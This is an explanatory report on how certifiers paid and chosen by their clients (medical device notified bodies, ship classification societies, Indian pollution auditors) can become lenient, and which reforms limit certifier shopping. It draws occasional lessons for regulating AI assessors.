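Quotes for a certificate ranged from €2,750 to €50,000, plus fees for annual checks. ITC's Seoul office quoted $17,000, four times the price its Czech headquarters had suggested. A supposedly separate company would advise on the application for another $12,000. An employee later admitted that the same people worked for both the office and the company, which made it easy to evade the ban on certifiers advising their clients.

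The same employee said Europe was easier than America because manufacturers paid the notified bodies, which therefore wanted applications to succeed. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* adds that one Czech body charged a different fee depending on whether the application passed. Illinois and California now forbid fees that depend on the result of an AI assessment.

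A sales pitch is weak evidence of how strictly a company will later do the work. Hungarian authorities found that no Hungarian body had issued a certificate, signed a contract or even made a formal offer. According to the Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*, the bodies knew the implant's risks and had too little data to go further. The boasts about success rates may also be weaker evidence of leniency than they seem, since a strict certifier could send a file back for correction until it passed.

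The 14 bodies were also not a random sample. The reporters concentrated on eastern Europe, and Miller's committee heard no criticism of British bodies. The Slovak case is the most damaging because reviewers actually examined a file in which the alarming test results were easy to see. Even so, they may have been incompetent rather than eager for the fee.

A later hoax produced a similar result. The Dutch journalist Jet Schouten proposed using the plastic netting from bags of supermarket oranges as a surgical mesh for women, and supported the proposal with a fake literature review. An Austrian notified body saw "no problem" with it in 2015, according to The Medical Republic's *Are we all just medical implant guinea pigs?*. Schouten also stopped before obtaining a certificate.

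### Missing figures on switching

British MPs said in UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* that they were shocked by evidence of manufacturers "forum shopping" among certifiers. The engineers' institution IMechE, reporting their committee's findings, said that some manufacturers turned down by one certifier had gone to another and got approval. But Miller conceded that nobody knew how common this was, because the system treated refusals as commercially confidential.

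A notified body could in principle ask the others whether they had refused a device, but it had no shared database to search and would have had to contact some 70 organisations. The MPs wanted a record of every approach a manufacturer made to a notified body, including unsuccessful ones.

Researchers ran into the same secrecy. Carl Heneghan and colleagues studied British alerts from 2006 to 2010 about faulty devices and asked the makers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details such as the approving body's name and the clinical data behind the approval. Only four manufacturers supplied them, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes a notified body that refused to release data and called itself "a client working on behalf of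 the manufacturer".

No one seems to have published recall rates for individual notified bodies. The CE mark on a higher-risk device carries a four-digit number identifying the notified body, so researchers could in principle count recalls of devices each body had certified. To calculate a rate, they would also need to know how many devices the body had certified in total. Even then, as with ships, a high rate could mean that the body was lax or that it attracted careless manufacturers.

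Regulators believed standards varied. The MHRA told Parliament of "general concern" about variable performance, and *Europeans are left to their own devices*, a BMJ article, cites an MHRA meeting that noted discrepancies between notified bodies. So there is good reason to think manufacturers could shop for leniency, and some evidence that they did, but no reliable estimate of how often.

### PIP's breast implants

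Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer whose breast implants went to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. Around 2000, its managers began filling some of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical gel. They kept the purchases out of the company's records and falsified invoices to make it look as if PIP had bought enough medical gel, according to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*. Because PIP used the two gels at random, a woman could not find out which she had without having her implants removed.

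PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German inspection company. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never looked at PIP's business records or had the implants examined, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) states. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence of the unapproved gel from TÜV.

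The EU moved breast implants into class III in 2003, so a notified body had to review the design file as well as the quality system. This didn't help, because PIP's file described an implant with medical gel. Even a perfect review would have approved that design, but the factory was often making a different product.

The French health regulator received warnings about PIP's implants in 2009, inspected the factory in March 2010 and uncovered the fraud. PIP went bankrupt that year. Mas received a four-year prison sentence in 2013.

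PIP was bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 and argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Two German courts rejected the claim. On appeal, Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body had to do.

The Court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. It also held that notified bodies do their work to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients could claim damages, according to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017). The German court then dismissed Schmitt's case because TÜV had no such evidence. In 2020, in another PIP case, the German court accepted that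 a negligent notified body can in principle be liable to patients.

French courts took much longer to settle on an answer:

- **November 2013:** A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV negligent and ordered interim payments of €3,000 to each woman in the case.
- **July 2015:** The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that judgment and held that TÜV had met its obligations.
- **January 2017:** In a separate case, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay €60 million to 20,000 women.
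- **October 2018:** France's highest court quashed the 2015 ruling and sent the case to Paris.
- **May 2021:** The Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent, in a case that involved about 2,700 women. Disputes over compensation continued.

None of these rulings found that TÜV knew of the fraud or ignored it to keep a client. The criminal court that sentenced Mas treated TÜV as one of those PIP had deceived. PIP had about 120 employees, while TÜV Rheinland is a multinational with revenue of €2.71 billion in 2024. TÜV would have had little commercial reason to risk its reputation for one small client's fees.

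PIP's deception explains more, but not everything. Schmitt may have been too optimistic about what checking the invoices would have revealed, since PIP had falsified them. But TÜV could have asked the supplier of the medical gel how much it had sold to PIP, or tested a few implants from the warehouse. The law allowed such checks without requiring them.

Fees could still have mattered indirectly. Unannounced visits and laboratory tests cost money and annoy clients, so a notified body that insisted on them when its rivals did not might have lost clients. Competition could therefore have kept inspections shallow everywhere, even if no notified body gave PIP special treatment. This fits what the undercover reporters heard about competition on price and speed. But no one has shown that TÜV limited its checks for this reason, and it may simply have done what the rules required.

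### Was Europe less safe than America?

In the United States, the FDA reviews high-risk devices itself. As with drugs, manufacturers pay it fees but can't go to another reviewer. The FDA also requires evidence that the riskiest devices are effective, whereas Europe required only that a device be safe and perform as its maker intended. Comparing the two systems therefore can't isolate the effect of payment.

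In May 2000, while TÜV was also inspecting the company, an FDA investigator visited PIP's plant and found at least eleven departures from good manufacturing practice. The FDA sent PIP a warning letter and did not approve its implants. But the inspection concerned implants filled with salt water, so it is not evidence that the FDA would have caught the silicone fraud.

Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, looked at 27 newly CE-marked cardiovascular devices. European approval came three to seven years before American approval, and only seven of the 27 also had FDA approval.

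The best study of safety is by Thomas Hwang and colleagues, in *Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices approved in the European Union and United States* (2016). They followed 309 heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that Europe had approved between 2005 and 2010:

| Where the device was first approved | Devices | Later subject to a safety alert or recall |
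|---|---|---|
| European Union | 232 | 62 (27%) |
| United States | 77 | 11 (14%) |

After adjustment for differences between the devices, those approved first in Europe were 2.9 times as likely to have an alert or recall at any given time after approval. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 6.2, but even the low end would be a meaningful difference.

Lenient certifiers may not account for all of that difference. A device's faults tend to emerge in the first country to use it, and the manufacturer can fix them or give up before applying elsewhere. Of the 232 devices approved first in Europe, 103 had no American approval, and some of their makers may have abandoned the American market after problems emerged. Companies may also take their least tested ideas to Europe because the law there requires less evidence. That would be a harm caused by Europe's rules, and it would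 remain even if taxpayers paid the notified bodies.

A management consultancy's earlier comparison of recalls from 2005 to 2009 found the two systems about equally safe. The American device industry's trade association paid for it. A study of assessors' independence should be read with some caution when the assessed industry funded it, especially since this one was not peer reviewed, as the systematic review points out.

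Cohen (2012), a BMJ editor who led the hip investigation, wrote about a leaked FDA report on unsafe or ineffective devices that Europe had allowed onto the market and the United States had not. Such cases show that slower review can protect patients, but they don't show how often it does. The FDA also had an interest in choosing examples that defended its own caution.

American review also has a large gap. Most devices that need FDA review go through a route called 510(k), where a manufacturer has to show only "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market. *From Registry to Reality* notes that the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government, said the route should be abolished because it could not assure safety. In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Diana Zuckerman and colleagues examined 113 recalls of devices that the FDA thought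 could cause serious harm or death. The FDA had cleared 71% of them through 510(k), and only 19% had gone through its strictest review.

The DePuy ASR total hip, the same general type of implant as the Changi, reached American patients through the FDA's 510(k) process before the company recalled it worldwide in 2010. The FDA is a public reviewer that manufacturers can't replace, but it still cleared a device with much the same danger, because the law let it rely on similarity to older devices.

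### The certifiers' defence

Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, conceded part of the case against them in *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article*. It argued that the system had met its objectives but needed better implementation, noted that the number of notified bodies had almost doubled as the EU grew, and welcomed stronger government supervision. It also made a previously voluntary code of conduct compulsory for its members, though that would do little about lenient bodies outside the association.

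The MHRA defended the model by arguing that private bodies could specialise and hire experts as demand grew, in a way that public agencies could not. It estimated that Europe had more than 400,000 different devices on the market and that over a thousand new class III devices arrived each year. It also feared that a second, central review would duplicate the work and delay new treatments.

Delays in approving a device can certainly kill patients. European doctors could use the Sapien heart valve from 2007, and the FDA approved it in November 2011. Surgeons insert the valve through an artery instead of opening the chest. In a trial of patients too frail for ordinary surgery, 31% of those who received the valve died within a year, compared with 51% of those who didn't. Four years' earlier access must have extended many European lives, though doctors who used the valve in 2007 did not yet have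 the trial's results.

Defenders also blame the law for failures that critics blame on payment. The DePuy hip, which the British body BSI certified in Europe, supports their argument. DePuy followed the European standards, which called for laboratory tests on machines that simulate walking. One version of the hip was then in class IIb and did not have to be tested in patients. BSI could have applied the rules honestly and still certified the hip.

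The law often let certifiers, known as notified bodies, decide how strict to be, and a certifier that made optional checks, such as unannounced visits, risked losing clients to one that didn't. The EU has since made unannounced visits compulsory, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

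## Can supervising the certifiers make up for client payment?

After the *Erika* sank and PIP's fraud came to light, the EU gave public authorities more power over certifiers, but it still let shipowners choose and pay their classification societies and manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies. This has made it harder for clients to escape a strict certifier, and many device certifiers have left the market. It is much less clear that ships or devices became safer as a result.

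### Overdue repairs follow the ship

Switching classification societies saves an owner money only if the new society doesn't insist on the repairs that the old one ordered. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009) removes much of that saving when a ship moves between "recognised organisations", the societies that EU states may authorise to inspect ships for them. The old society must give the new one the ship's complete file and point out every overdue survey, overdue repair and operating restriction. The new society can't issue certificates until the owner has completed the overdue surveys and repairs as the old society specified.

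Suppose the old society has ordered $2 million of steel repairs, due by 1 March. An owner who leaves in April gains nothing, because the new society has to insist on the same repairs. An owner who leaves in February is better off, because the new society can issue certificates before the work is done, even though it will see the order in the file. The closer examination that RINA ordered for the *Erika* was not yet due when the ship sank, so this rule would not have delayed new certificates if the owner had changed societies in the meantime.

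IACS members had already agreed transfer rules among themselves, and the EU first put such a rule into law in 2001, in response to the *Erika*. The 2009 regulation also requires a society to report transfers, suspensions and overdue repairs within 72 hours to the database that port inspectors use, and to publish them on its website. If a ship is changing societies for safety reasons, the new society must first let the flag state say whether the ship needs a full inspection.

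These rules bind only recognised societies, of which there were just eleven in 2015, so an owner could still move a bad ship to a society with no duty to enforce the old one's orders. The rules also cover only defects already recorded, so an owner who expects the new society to find fewer defects at its next survey still has a reason to switch.

### Who inspects the societies

The European Commission must assess every recognised society at least once every two years. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), which the EU set up after the *Erika*, carries out the inspections. The Commission's *Progress in the implementation of Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2016) counts 111 visits between June 2009 and the end of 2014, of which 31 were to head offices, 66 to branch offices and 14 to ships. The marine surveyors' institute IIMS puts EMSA's total at more than 300 inspections over two decades.

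Office visits can uncover serious faults. In one case, inspectors noticed that a society had repeatedly failed to apply an international rule on ship construction. They traced the failure to how the society updated its own rules. The society then changed its system and drew up a plan to re-inspect the ships that might have been affected.

But EMSA boarded fewer than three ships a year, so a surveyor who let one corroded tanker sail to keep a client had little to fear from the agency. The PCAOB's inspectors, by contrast, regularly examine individual company audits.

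The Commission can order a society to correct its faults, fine it up to 5% of its average annual turnover from the relevant work, and withdraw its recognition. A society also loses its recognition if it tries to insure itself against a fine. By February 2016 the Commission had not used any of these powers, and it said it had not needed to because the societies cooperated. That may be true, since a credible threat rarely has to be carried out. But member states had also never suspended a society's authorisation under the 2009 rules. They had not reported a single case of a dangerous ship or of particularly negligent work by a society either, although their port inspectors detained hundreds of ships a year. It seems more likely that states neglected to report such cases than that none occurred.

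Two small societies did lose their place on the EU's list when their limited recognition expired and the Commission did not renew it, RINAVE in 2008 and the Hellenic Register of Shipping in 2010. Letting a licence expire is easier than revoking it, because the certifier has to show that it deserves another term. States that license AI assessors could also issue licences that expire, especially if they have so few assessors that they would be reluctant to revoke a licence.

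Another EU condition would be much harder to copy for AI assessors. A recognised society must not be "substantially dependent on a single commercial enterprise for its revenue". A society with thousands of clients can easily meet this condition, but if three AI assessors shared six developers equally, each would have two clients and get half its income from each.

The regulation also required the societies to set up a joint body to assess and certify their quality management. They founded it in London in November 2010 as a non-profit company, and according to the European Parliament, the Commission was generally satisfied with its development. The body mainly checks whether a society has sound procedures and follows them. A society could pass that check and still have a surveyor who decides every doubtful case in the owner's favor.

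### The societies' club and competition law

IACS sets minimum technical requirements for its members, which helps stop them from competing by loosening their rules. But IACS can also shut out rivals. In May 2009 the European Commission sent it a preliminary assessment that raised competition concerns, including that IACS might have prevented other societies from joining (*Commission paves way for more competition in ship classification market*, 2009).

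IACS settled the case in October 2009 by making binding commitments, without admitting it had broken the law. As IACS's *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification* sets out, it agreed to admit any society that met published criteria and to let an independent board hear appeals from those it rejected. Societies outside IACS could take part in its technical working groups and use its technical requirements for free.

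The settlement kept the minimum standard and opened membership to anyone who could meet it. This is a sensible compromise, because a strict standard doesn't require a closed market. Any association of AI assessors that decides who counts as competent will face the same question of how to keep its standard without shutting out qualified assessors. Published entry criteria with a right of appeal would be a good start.

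IACS also agreed that accredited outside auditors would check whether its members complied with its quality scheme. But members would each be assessed by "their chosen" auditor, so they could shop for a lenient one, just as their own clients could shop for a lenient classification society.

### A public league table

The most useful supervision of classification societies may come from port inspectors, who visit far more ships than EMSA does. The Paris MoU publishes a yearly ranking of societies based on three years of inspections. The ranking counts only detentions for which inspectors hold the society partly responsible, such as those for a serious defect that its surveyor should have caught.

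The ranking allows for chance. It takes 2% as the yardstick for such detentions and calculates a middle band for a society with *N* inspections:

0.02 × *N* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98 × *N*))

A society with fewer detentions than the band is a high performer, one within it is a medium performer, and one above it is a low or very low performer. The latest ranking covers 2023 to 2025 and has 11 high, 18 medium and 3 low performers, one of which is a catch-all category called "Other". The figures below come from the Paris MoU's *Recognized Organization Performance Table 2023-2025* (2026).

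| Society | Inspections | Detentions linked to the society | Rate | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | High |
| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% | High |
| Croatian Register of Shipping | 220 | 1 | 0.45% | Medium |
| International Register of Shipping | 371 | 7 | 1.9% | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | Low |
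| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% | Low |

Nippon Kaiji Kyokai ranks above the Croatian Register despite a slightly higher detention rate, because the Croatian Register's 220 inspections are too few to show that a society's detention rate is clearly below 2%. The standard is also easy for large societies to meet: Nippon Kaiji Kyokai could have had more than three times as many detentions and still been a high performer. The ranking therefore identifies the worst small societies but puts no pressure on a large one that becomes a little more lenient.

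Port authorities use the ranking when they calculate each ship's risk. A low-risk ship can go two or three years between routine inspections, while a high-risk ship gets one every five or six months. An owner who moves to a lax society may therefore face more inspections and delays. A lenient certificate is worth less to clients if it leads to more inspections by an authority they can't choose.

The latest results are not reassuring. Inspectors detained ships in 4.18% of inspections in 2025, up from 2.99% in 2019, although the rate was about 3.9% in 2016 and 2017. The Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports that serious defects linked to societies remain more common than in earlier years and describes "a measurable decline in the quality of certain ROs" (recognised organisations). Yet in a separate notice, the Paris MoU (2026) found "no concerning trends" in their performance. Both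 statements can be true if the notice refers to the performance categories, which have hardly changed, but anyone who read only the notice would miss the warning.

### Surprise visits after PIP

The EU first tightened supervision of notified bodies in 2013, under the old device law. Until then each country had designated and monitored its own. After PIP, inspectors from other countries and the Commission began to join the national authority when it assessed a notified body, and a regulation of September 2013 made these joint assessments part of the designation process.

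In a recommendation issued at the same time, the Commission asked notified bodies to make several factory checks, none of which TÜV Rheinland had made at PIP. They were to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years, with two auditors, and examine recently made devices. They were also to check whether the raw material a manufacturer had bought matched the number of devices it had made.

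The recommendation was not binding, but it made surprise visits less commercially risky for certifiers, because a manufacturer can't avoid the visits by switching certifiers if they all make them.

### The Medical Device Regulation

The EU replaced the old law with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. Every notified body had to apply for designation again, and a joint team of national and Commission experts took part in the assessment. National authorities now also back-check notified bodies by reviewing samples of the files those bodies have assessed.

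The regulation bans notified bodies from advising the manufacturers they assess, and from having links to any organisation that does. This would rule out the kind of linked consultancy that the BMJ's undercover reporters found in Seoul. Someone who used to work for a manufacturer can't assess it for three years after joining a notified body. Pay can't depend on the results of assessments, and senior managers have to publish their interests.

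Notified bodies must also rotate their staff, and a lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. Surprise visits became compulsory, but the minimum is one every five years, whereas the Commission had recommended one every three.

Three rules deal directly with certifier shopping:

- A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment.
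- It has to declare whether another body has refused the device, or whether it withdrew an earlier application before a decision.
- A notified body has to tell the others when a manufacturer withdraws an application.

In the earlier example, one certifier in ten would approve a bad device, and a manufacturer that tried seven of them had a 52% chance of approval. Suppose that certifiers who know of an earlier refusal examine the device more closely, so that only one in fifty of them would approve it. The chance of approval within seven attempts then falls to 20%. Trying certifiers one at a time is also slow. Certification of a device and its maker's quality system usually takes between 13 and 24 months, so if refusals took as long, seven attempts would take more than seven years.

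These rules work best if certifiers can check what a manufacturer tells them. The EU's planned shared database, EUDAMED, was delayed for years. Its section on notified bodies and certificates opened for voluntary use in 2021, and a Commission decision made it compulsory only from 28 May 2026, nine years after the EU adopted the regulation.

Most refusals are also weak evidence about a device's safety. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) reports on 1,149 refused applications. In 55% of them, the notified body wasn't designated for that kind of device. Another 16% were incomplete, and in 13% the manufacturer had misclassified the product. Certifiers therefore need to know the reason for a refusal, or they may learn to ignore the warning.

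### What strictness cost

By October 2025 there were 51 notified bodies under the new regulation, six of which had not been designated under the old law. Since Europe had 70 to 80 in 2012, at least 25 to 35 had lost or given up their designation. Stricter supervision doesn't account for all of these departures. Some bodies merged, and British ones lost their status when the United Kingdom left the EU. Others decided that the work was no longer worthwhile, as Lloyd's Register's certification business did when it withdrew from medical devices in 2019.

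The shortage was worst at the start. When the regulation took effect in May 2021, only about 20 certifiers had been designated, and they had to reassess devices that the old certifiers had approved as well as new ones. Designating a certifier took 1,041 days on average, or nearly three years, though the most recent designation took 745 days. According to the Commission's evaluation, the two longest steps involved the certifier correcting its faults and the national authority checking the corrections. The joint team took part in neither step, so international inspection was not the main cause of the delay.

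The EU repeatedly postponed the deadlines for moving existing devices to the new rules, partly because of the pandemic. High-risk devices now have until December 2027 and medium-risk devices until December 2028. The evaluation also finds that some manufacturers have cut their product ranges or left the market, especially makers of devices for rare conditions. A patient who needs a withdrawn device may be worse off than a patient who uses an imperfectly assessed one.

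Manufacturers cause about half of the waiting. In one survey, 71% of notified bodies said that more than half of the clinical reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. However, notified bodies' staff spend more than 30% of their time on administrative and support work instead of assessment.

Every notified body publishes its prices, but most don't use the standard list that regulators drew up, so manufacturers may struggle to find the cheapest certifier. This weakens price competition without making certifiers stricter.

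Supervision may have protected certifiers' independence partly by making them scarce. A certifier with a long waiting list can replace a departing client at once, so it loses almost no income by being strict. That protection will weaken as more bodies win designation. According to the evaluation, capacity for medical devices has returned to about its old level, and another 12 applications were pending in October 2025.

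The Commission published its evaluation in December 2025 with a proposal to simplify the device rules. The proposal would replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews that depend on risk. It can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on a text. Manufacturers would save money through fewer renewals, but certifiers would no longer have a fixed date on which they must look at the whole file again.

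### Did safety improve?

The evaluation reports no major device safety crisis since the new regulation. This is weak evidence that the regulation works, because it had applied for only about four and a half years when the evaluation came out. PIP sold fraudulent implants for about ten years before anyone stopped it. Also, many devices now in use still rely on certificates issued under the old law.

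Nobody can make a good comparison with the past either. Before 2017 the EU had no consolidated statistics on device safety, and the pandemic disrupted both the supply and the inspection of devices. A rise in alerts about faulty devices could mean that devices had become more dangerous or that manufacturers had become better at reporting faults.

The evidence on how well supervision works is discouraging. The evaluation finds that national authorities still designate and monitor notified bodies unevenly, without direct central oversight. More economic operators (mainly manufacturers) disagree than agree that notified bodies' work has become more consistent. They have an interest in complaining about strict rules, but inconsistency is a safety problem too. A certificate is valid throughout the EU, so one lax national authority can let a lenient certifier serve the whole market.

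Opinions about trust also differ according to who gains from the system. In one survey, 71% of consultants and notified bodies thought the new rules had increased trust, compared with 46% of manufacturers and trade associations. These opinions provide little evidence about whether patients are safer.

The data are better for ships, and the supervised societies do well. In the latest Paris MoU ranking, the eleven societies that the EU recognised in 2015 had 165 detentions linked to them in about 69,000 inspections, a rate of 0.24%. The rate for all other societies combined was 2.6%. Recognition is therefore a useful signal of quality, but the gap doesn't show that EMSA's inspections produced that quality, because the EU recognises societies that already have good records and careful owners prefer them.

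Shipping losses began falling well before the 2009 regulation, so their long decline doesn't show whether supervision worked. Supervision probably helped correct some poor procedures, such as the outdated rules EMSA found. There is no good estimate of how many accidents it prevented, and the recent rise in detentions suggests that it doesn't reliably keep standards improving.

### Which rules stop shopping

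Most of these reforms raise the minimum standard for every certifier, but fewer reduce what a client can gain by switching to a more lenient one.

| Rule | Main effect on shopping | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue repairs follow the ship | Direct: the owner can't escape them by moving | Binds only EU-recognised societies |
| Ships with poorly ranked societies face more port inspections | Direct: a lax society can cost the owner time | Hardly separates the large societies |
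| No applications to two notified bodies at once | Direct: slows the search for a lenient one | Doesn't cover informal enquiries |
| Manufacturers disclose earlier refusals | Direct: warns the next certifier | Most refusals have nothing to do with safety |
| EMSA inspections, fines and the joint quality body | Indirect: raise the minimum | Few checks of individual ships |
| Joint designation of notified bodies | Indirect: keeps out the weakest | National authorities still differ |
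| Compulsory surprise visits | Indirect: every certifier has to make them | As few as one in five years |

A higher minimum standard also gives clients less reason to shop for a lenient certifier, since they gain most when certifiers differ widely. But it can't remove differences that come from judgement, such as how much corrosion or how little clinical data a certifier will accept. Staff rotation stops one auditor from growing too close to a manufacturer, but the certifier still wants to keep that manufacturer as a client.

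The device rules are weaker than the ship rules when a client switches certifiers. A manufacturer that changes notified body must agree on the arrangements, including the transfer of documents, with the new body and, "where practicable", the old one. The rule on such changes doesn't require the manufacturer to resolve the old body's outstanding objections first. The ship rule would be easy to copy for AI. A law could require a developer's old auditor to hand over its file and forbid the new one to sign a report until the developer had dealt with every overdue finding.

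The ban on double applications also starts too late, because it covers only formal applications. A manufacturer can still talk to several notified bodies, ask each how it would handle a doubtful device, and apply to the one with the most encouraging answer, as the undercover reporters did with 14 bodies in 2012.

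## Does the harm come from who pays or from who chooses?

After Europe's reforms, shipowners and device manufacturers still both chose and paid their certifiers, so their history can't show whether choosing or paying does more harm. The answer matters because a government can take away a client's choice of certifier more cheaply than it can find someone else to pay. Only a few studies come close to separating the effects of choosing and paying.

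### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that different rules make assessors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the scheme's safeguards, auditors need technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, can audit the same plant for at most three years running, and can lose their certificate for a false report.

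Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about $480, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly $800. At those prices, some auditors were probably inventing readings instead of taking samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old rules and put 233, picked at random, under new ones for two years:

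- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool of research money paid the auditor a flat $900, so the plant paid nothing.
- Engineering colleges back-checked 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same place.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

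Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors had reported 73% of these plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. They found 59% of the plants over the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports. A made-up reading just under the limit is convenient because the plant passes without looking suspiciously clean.

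Across all pollutants, 56% of the back-check readings at these plants were within the limits, and auditors wrongly reported another 29% as within them. The new rules cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Even under the new rules, auditors reported 39% of the dust readings as just below the limit, while back-checks found 14% there.

The same audit firms evidently did more honest work when their incentives changed, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. Nine firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules.

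About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For organic waste in water, that would be a reduction of about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the experimenters' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. But the estimate relies on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

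Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. The dirtiest plants therefore had much more to fear from honest reports than the rest did.

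### Five changes at once

The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much the auditor earned, whether anyone checked the readings and, in the second year, whether auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. Each plant got all of these changes or none, because 473 plants were too few to test them separately. The 80% fall in false passes is therefore their combined effect, and the experiment does not show how much of it, if any, came from changing who paid.

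In the first season, a year before the bonuses began, auditors already reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the other changes had some effect on their own. When the bonuses started, reported pollution at those plants rose by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonuses helped, although something else could have changed at the same time.

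Tentative evidence also suggests that checking matters. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that a second visit was possible there too.

Higher pay alone is a poor explanation. If auditors had misreported only because they were short of money, the extra income should have improved their work at every plant. Honest sampling also cost about $520 more per plant than inventing the readings, while the new fee was only about $420 above the old average. If nobody had been checking, a typical auditor would have made more money by taking the higher fee and still inventing readings.

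Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, so back-checks alone are a weak deterrent. If nobody checks the auditors' work, a plant can secretly pay its assigned auditor. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, even an auditor who doesn't need to please the plant has a reason to skip it. A government that copies only one part may therefore get much less than that part's share of the 80%.

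The experiment was probably worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues estimate that it cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also followed the plants for only two years, and warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might start to collude with the auditors.

### What India adopted

The Gujarat regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, and introduced the first two in January 2015 after the High Court agreed. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the regulator never introduced the back-checks. Officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie, which supported the experiment,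 suspects that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, held up the back-checks.

The statewide scheme also brought back client payment. According to J-PAL, factories pay a fixed price for their audits, and software assigns the auditors, so neither the factory nor the regulator chooses them. This is close to an ideal test of whether removing the client's choice is enough to keep auditors truthful, but neither J-PAL nor 3ie reports any measurement of how truthful they have been since 2015.

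Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on similar schemes but changed nothing. As of 2019, factories there only had to certify their own compliance once a year. Neither state had an established group of private pollution auditors, and their regulators could have faced lawsuits for going beyond national law.

India's national law changed in August 2025, when the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued Environment Audit Rules under which auditors get their projects by "a random assignment method". Auditors may not check work they did themselves, such as a project's environmental impact assessment. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. They are also inconsistent about who chooses the auditor, because an auditor's listed tasks include audits assigned by the project's owner. Guidelines that let owners use that clause freely could undo the random assignment.

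### Paying without choosing

A laboratory experiment separates payment from choice more cleanly than the Gujarat study did. In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés had people play firms and auditors in a game modelled on audits of suppliers' social responsibility. Each firm was either good or bad. The auditor saw suggestive but inconclusive evidence of which it was, then reported the firm as good or bad.

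Every auditor earned 60 tokens per audit, whatever the report said. In one version of the game, the experimenters paid. In another, the firm paid an auditor it had not chosen. In a third, the firm paid and could choose its auditor after seeing how often each one had given good reports in earlier rounds.

| Who paid and who chose | Good reports, first study | Good reports, second study |
|---|---|---|
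| Experimenters paid, random matching | 64% | 62% |
| Firm paid, random matching | 60% | 64% |
| Firm paid and chose | 74% | 69% |

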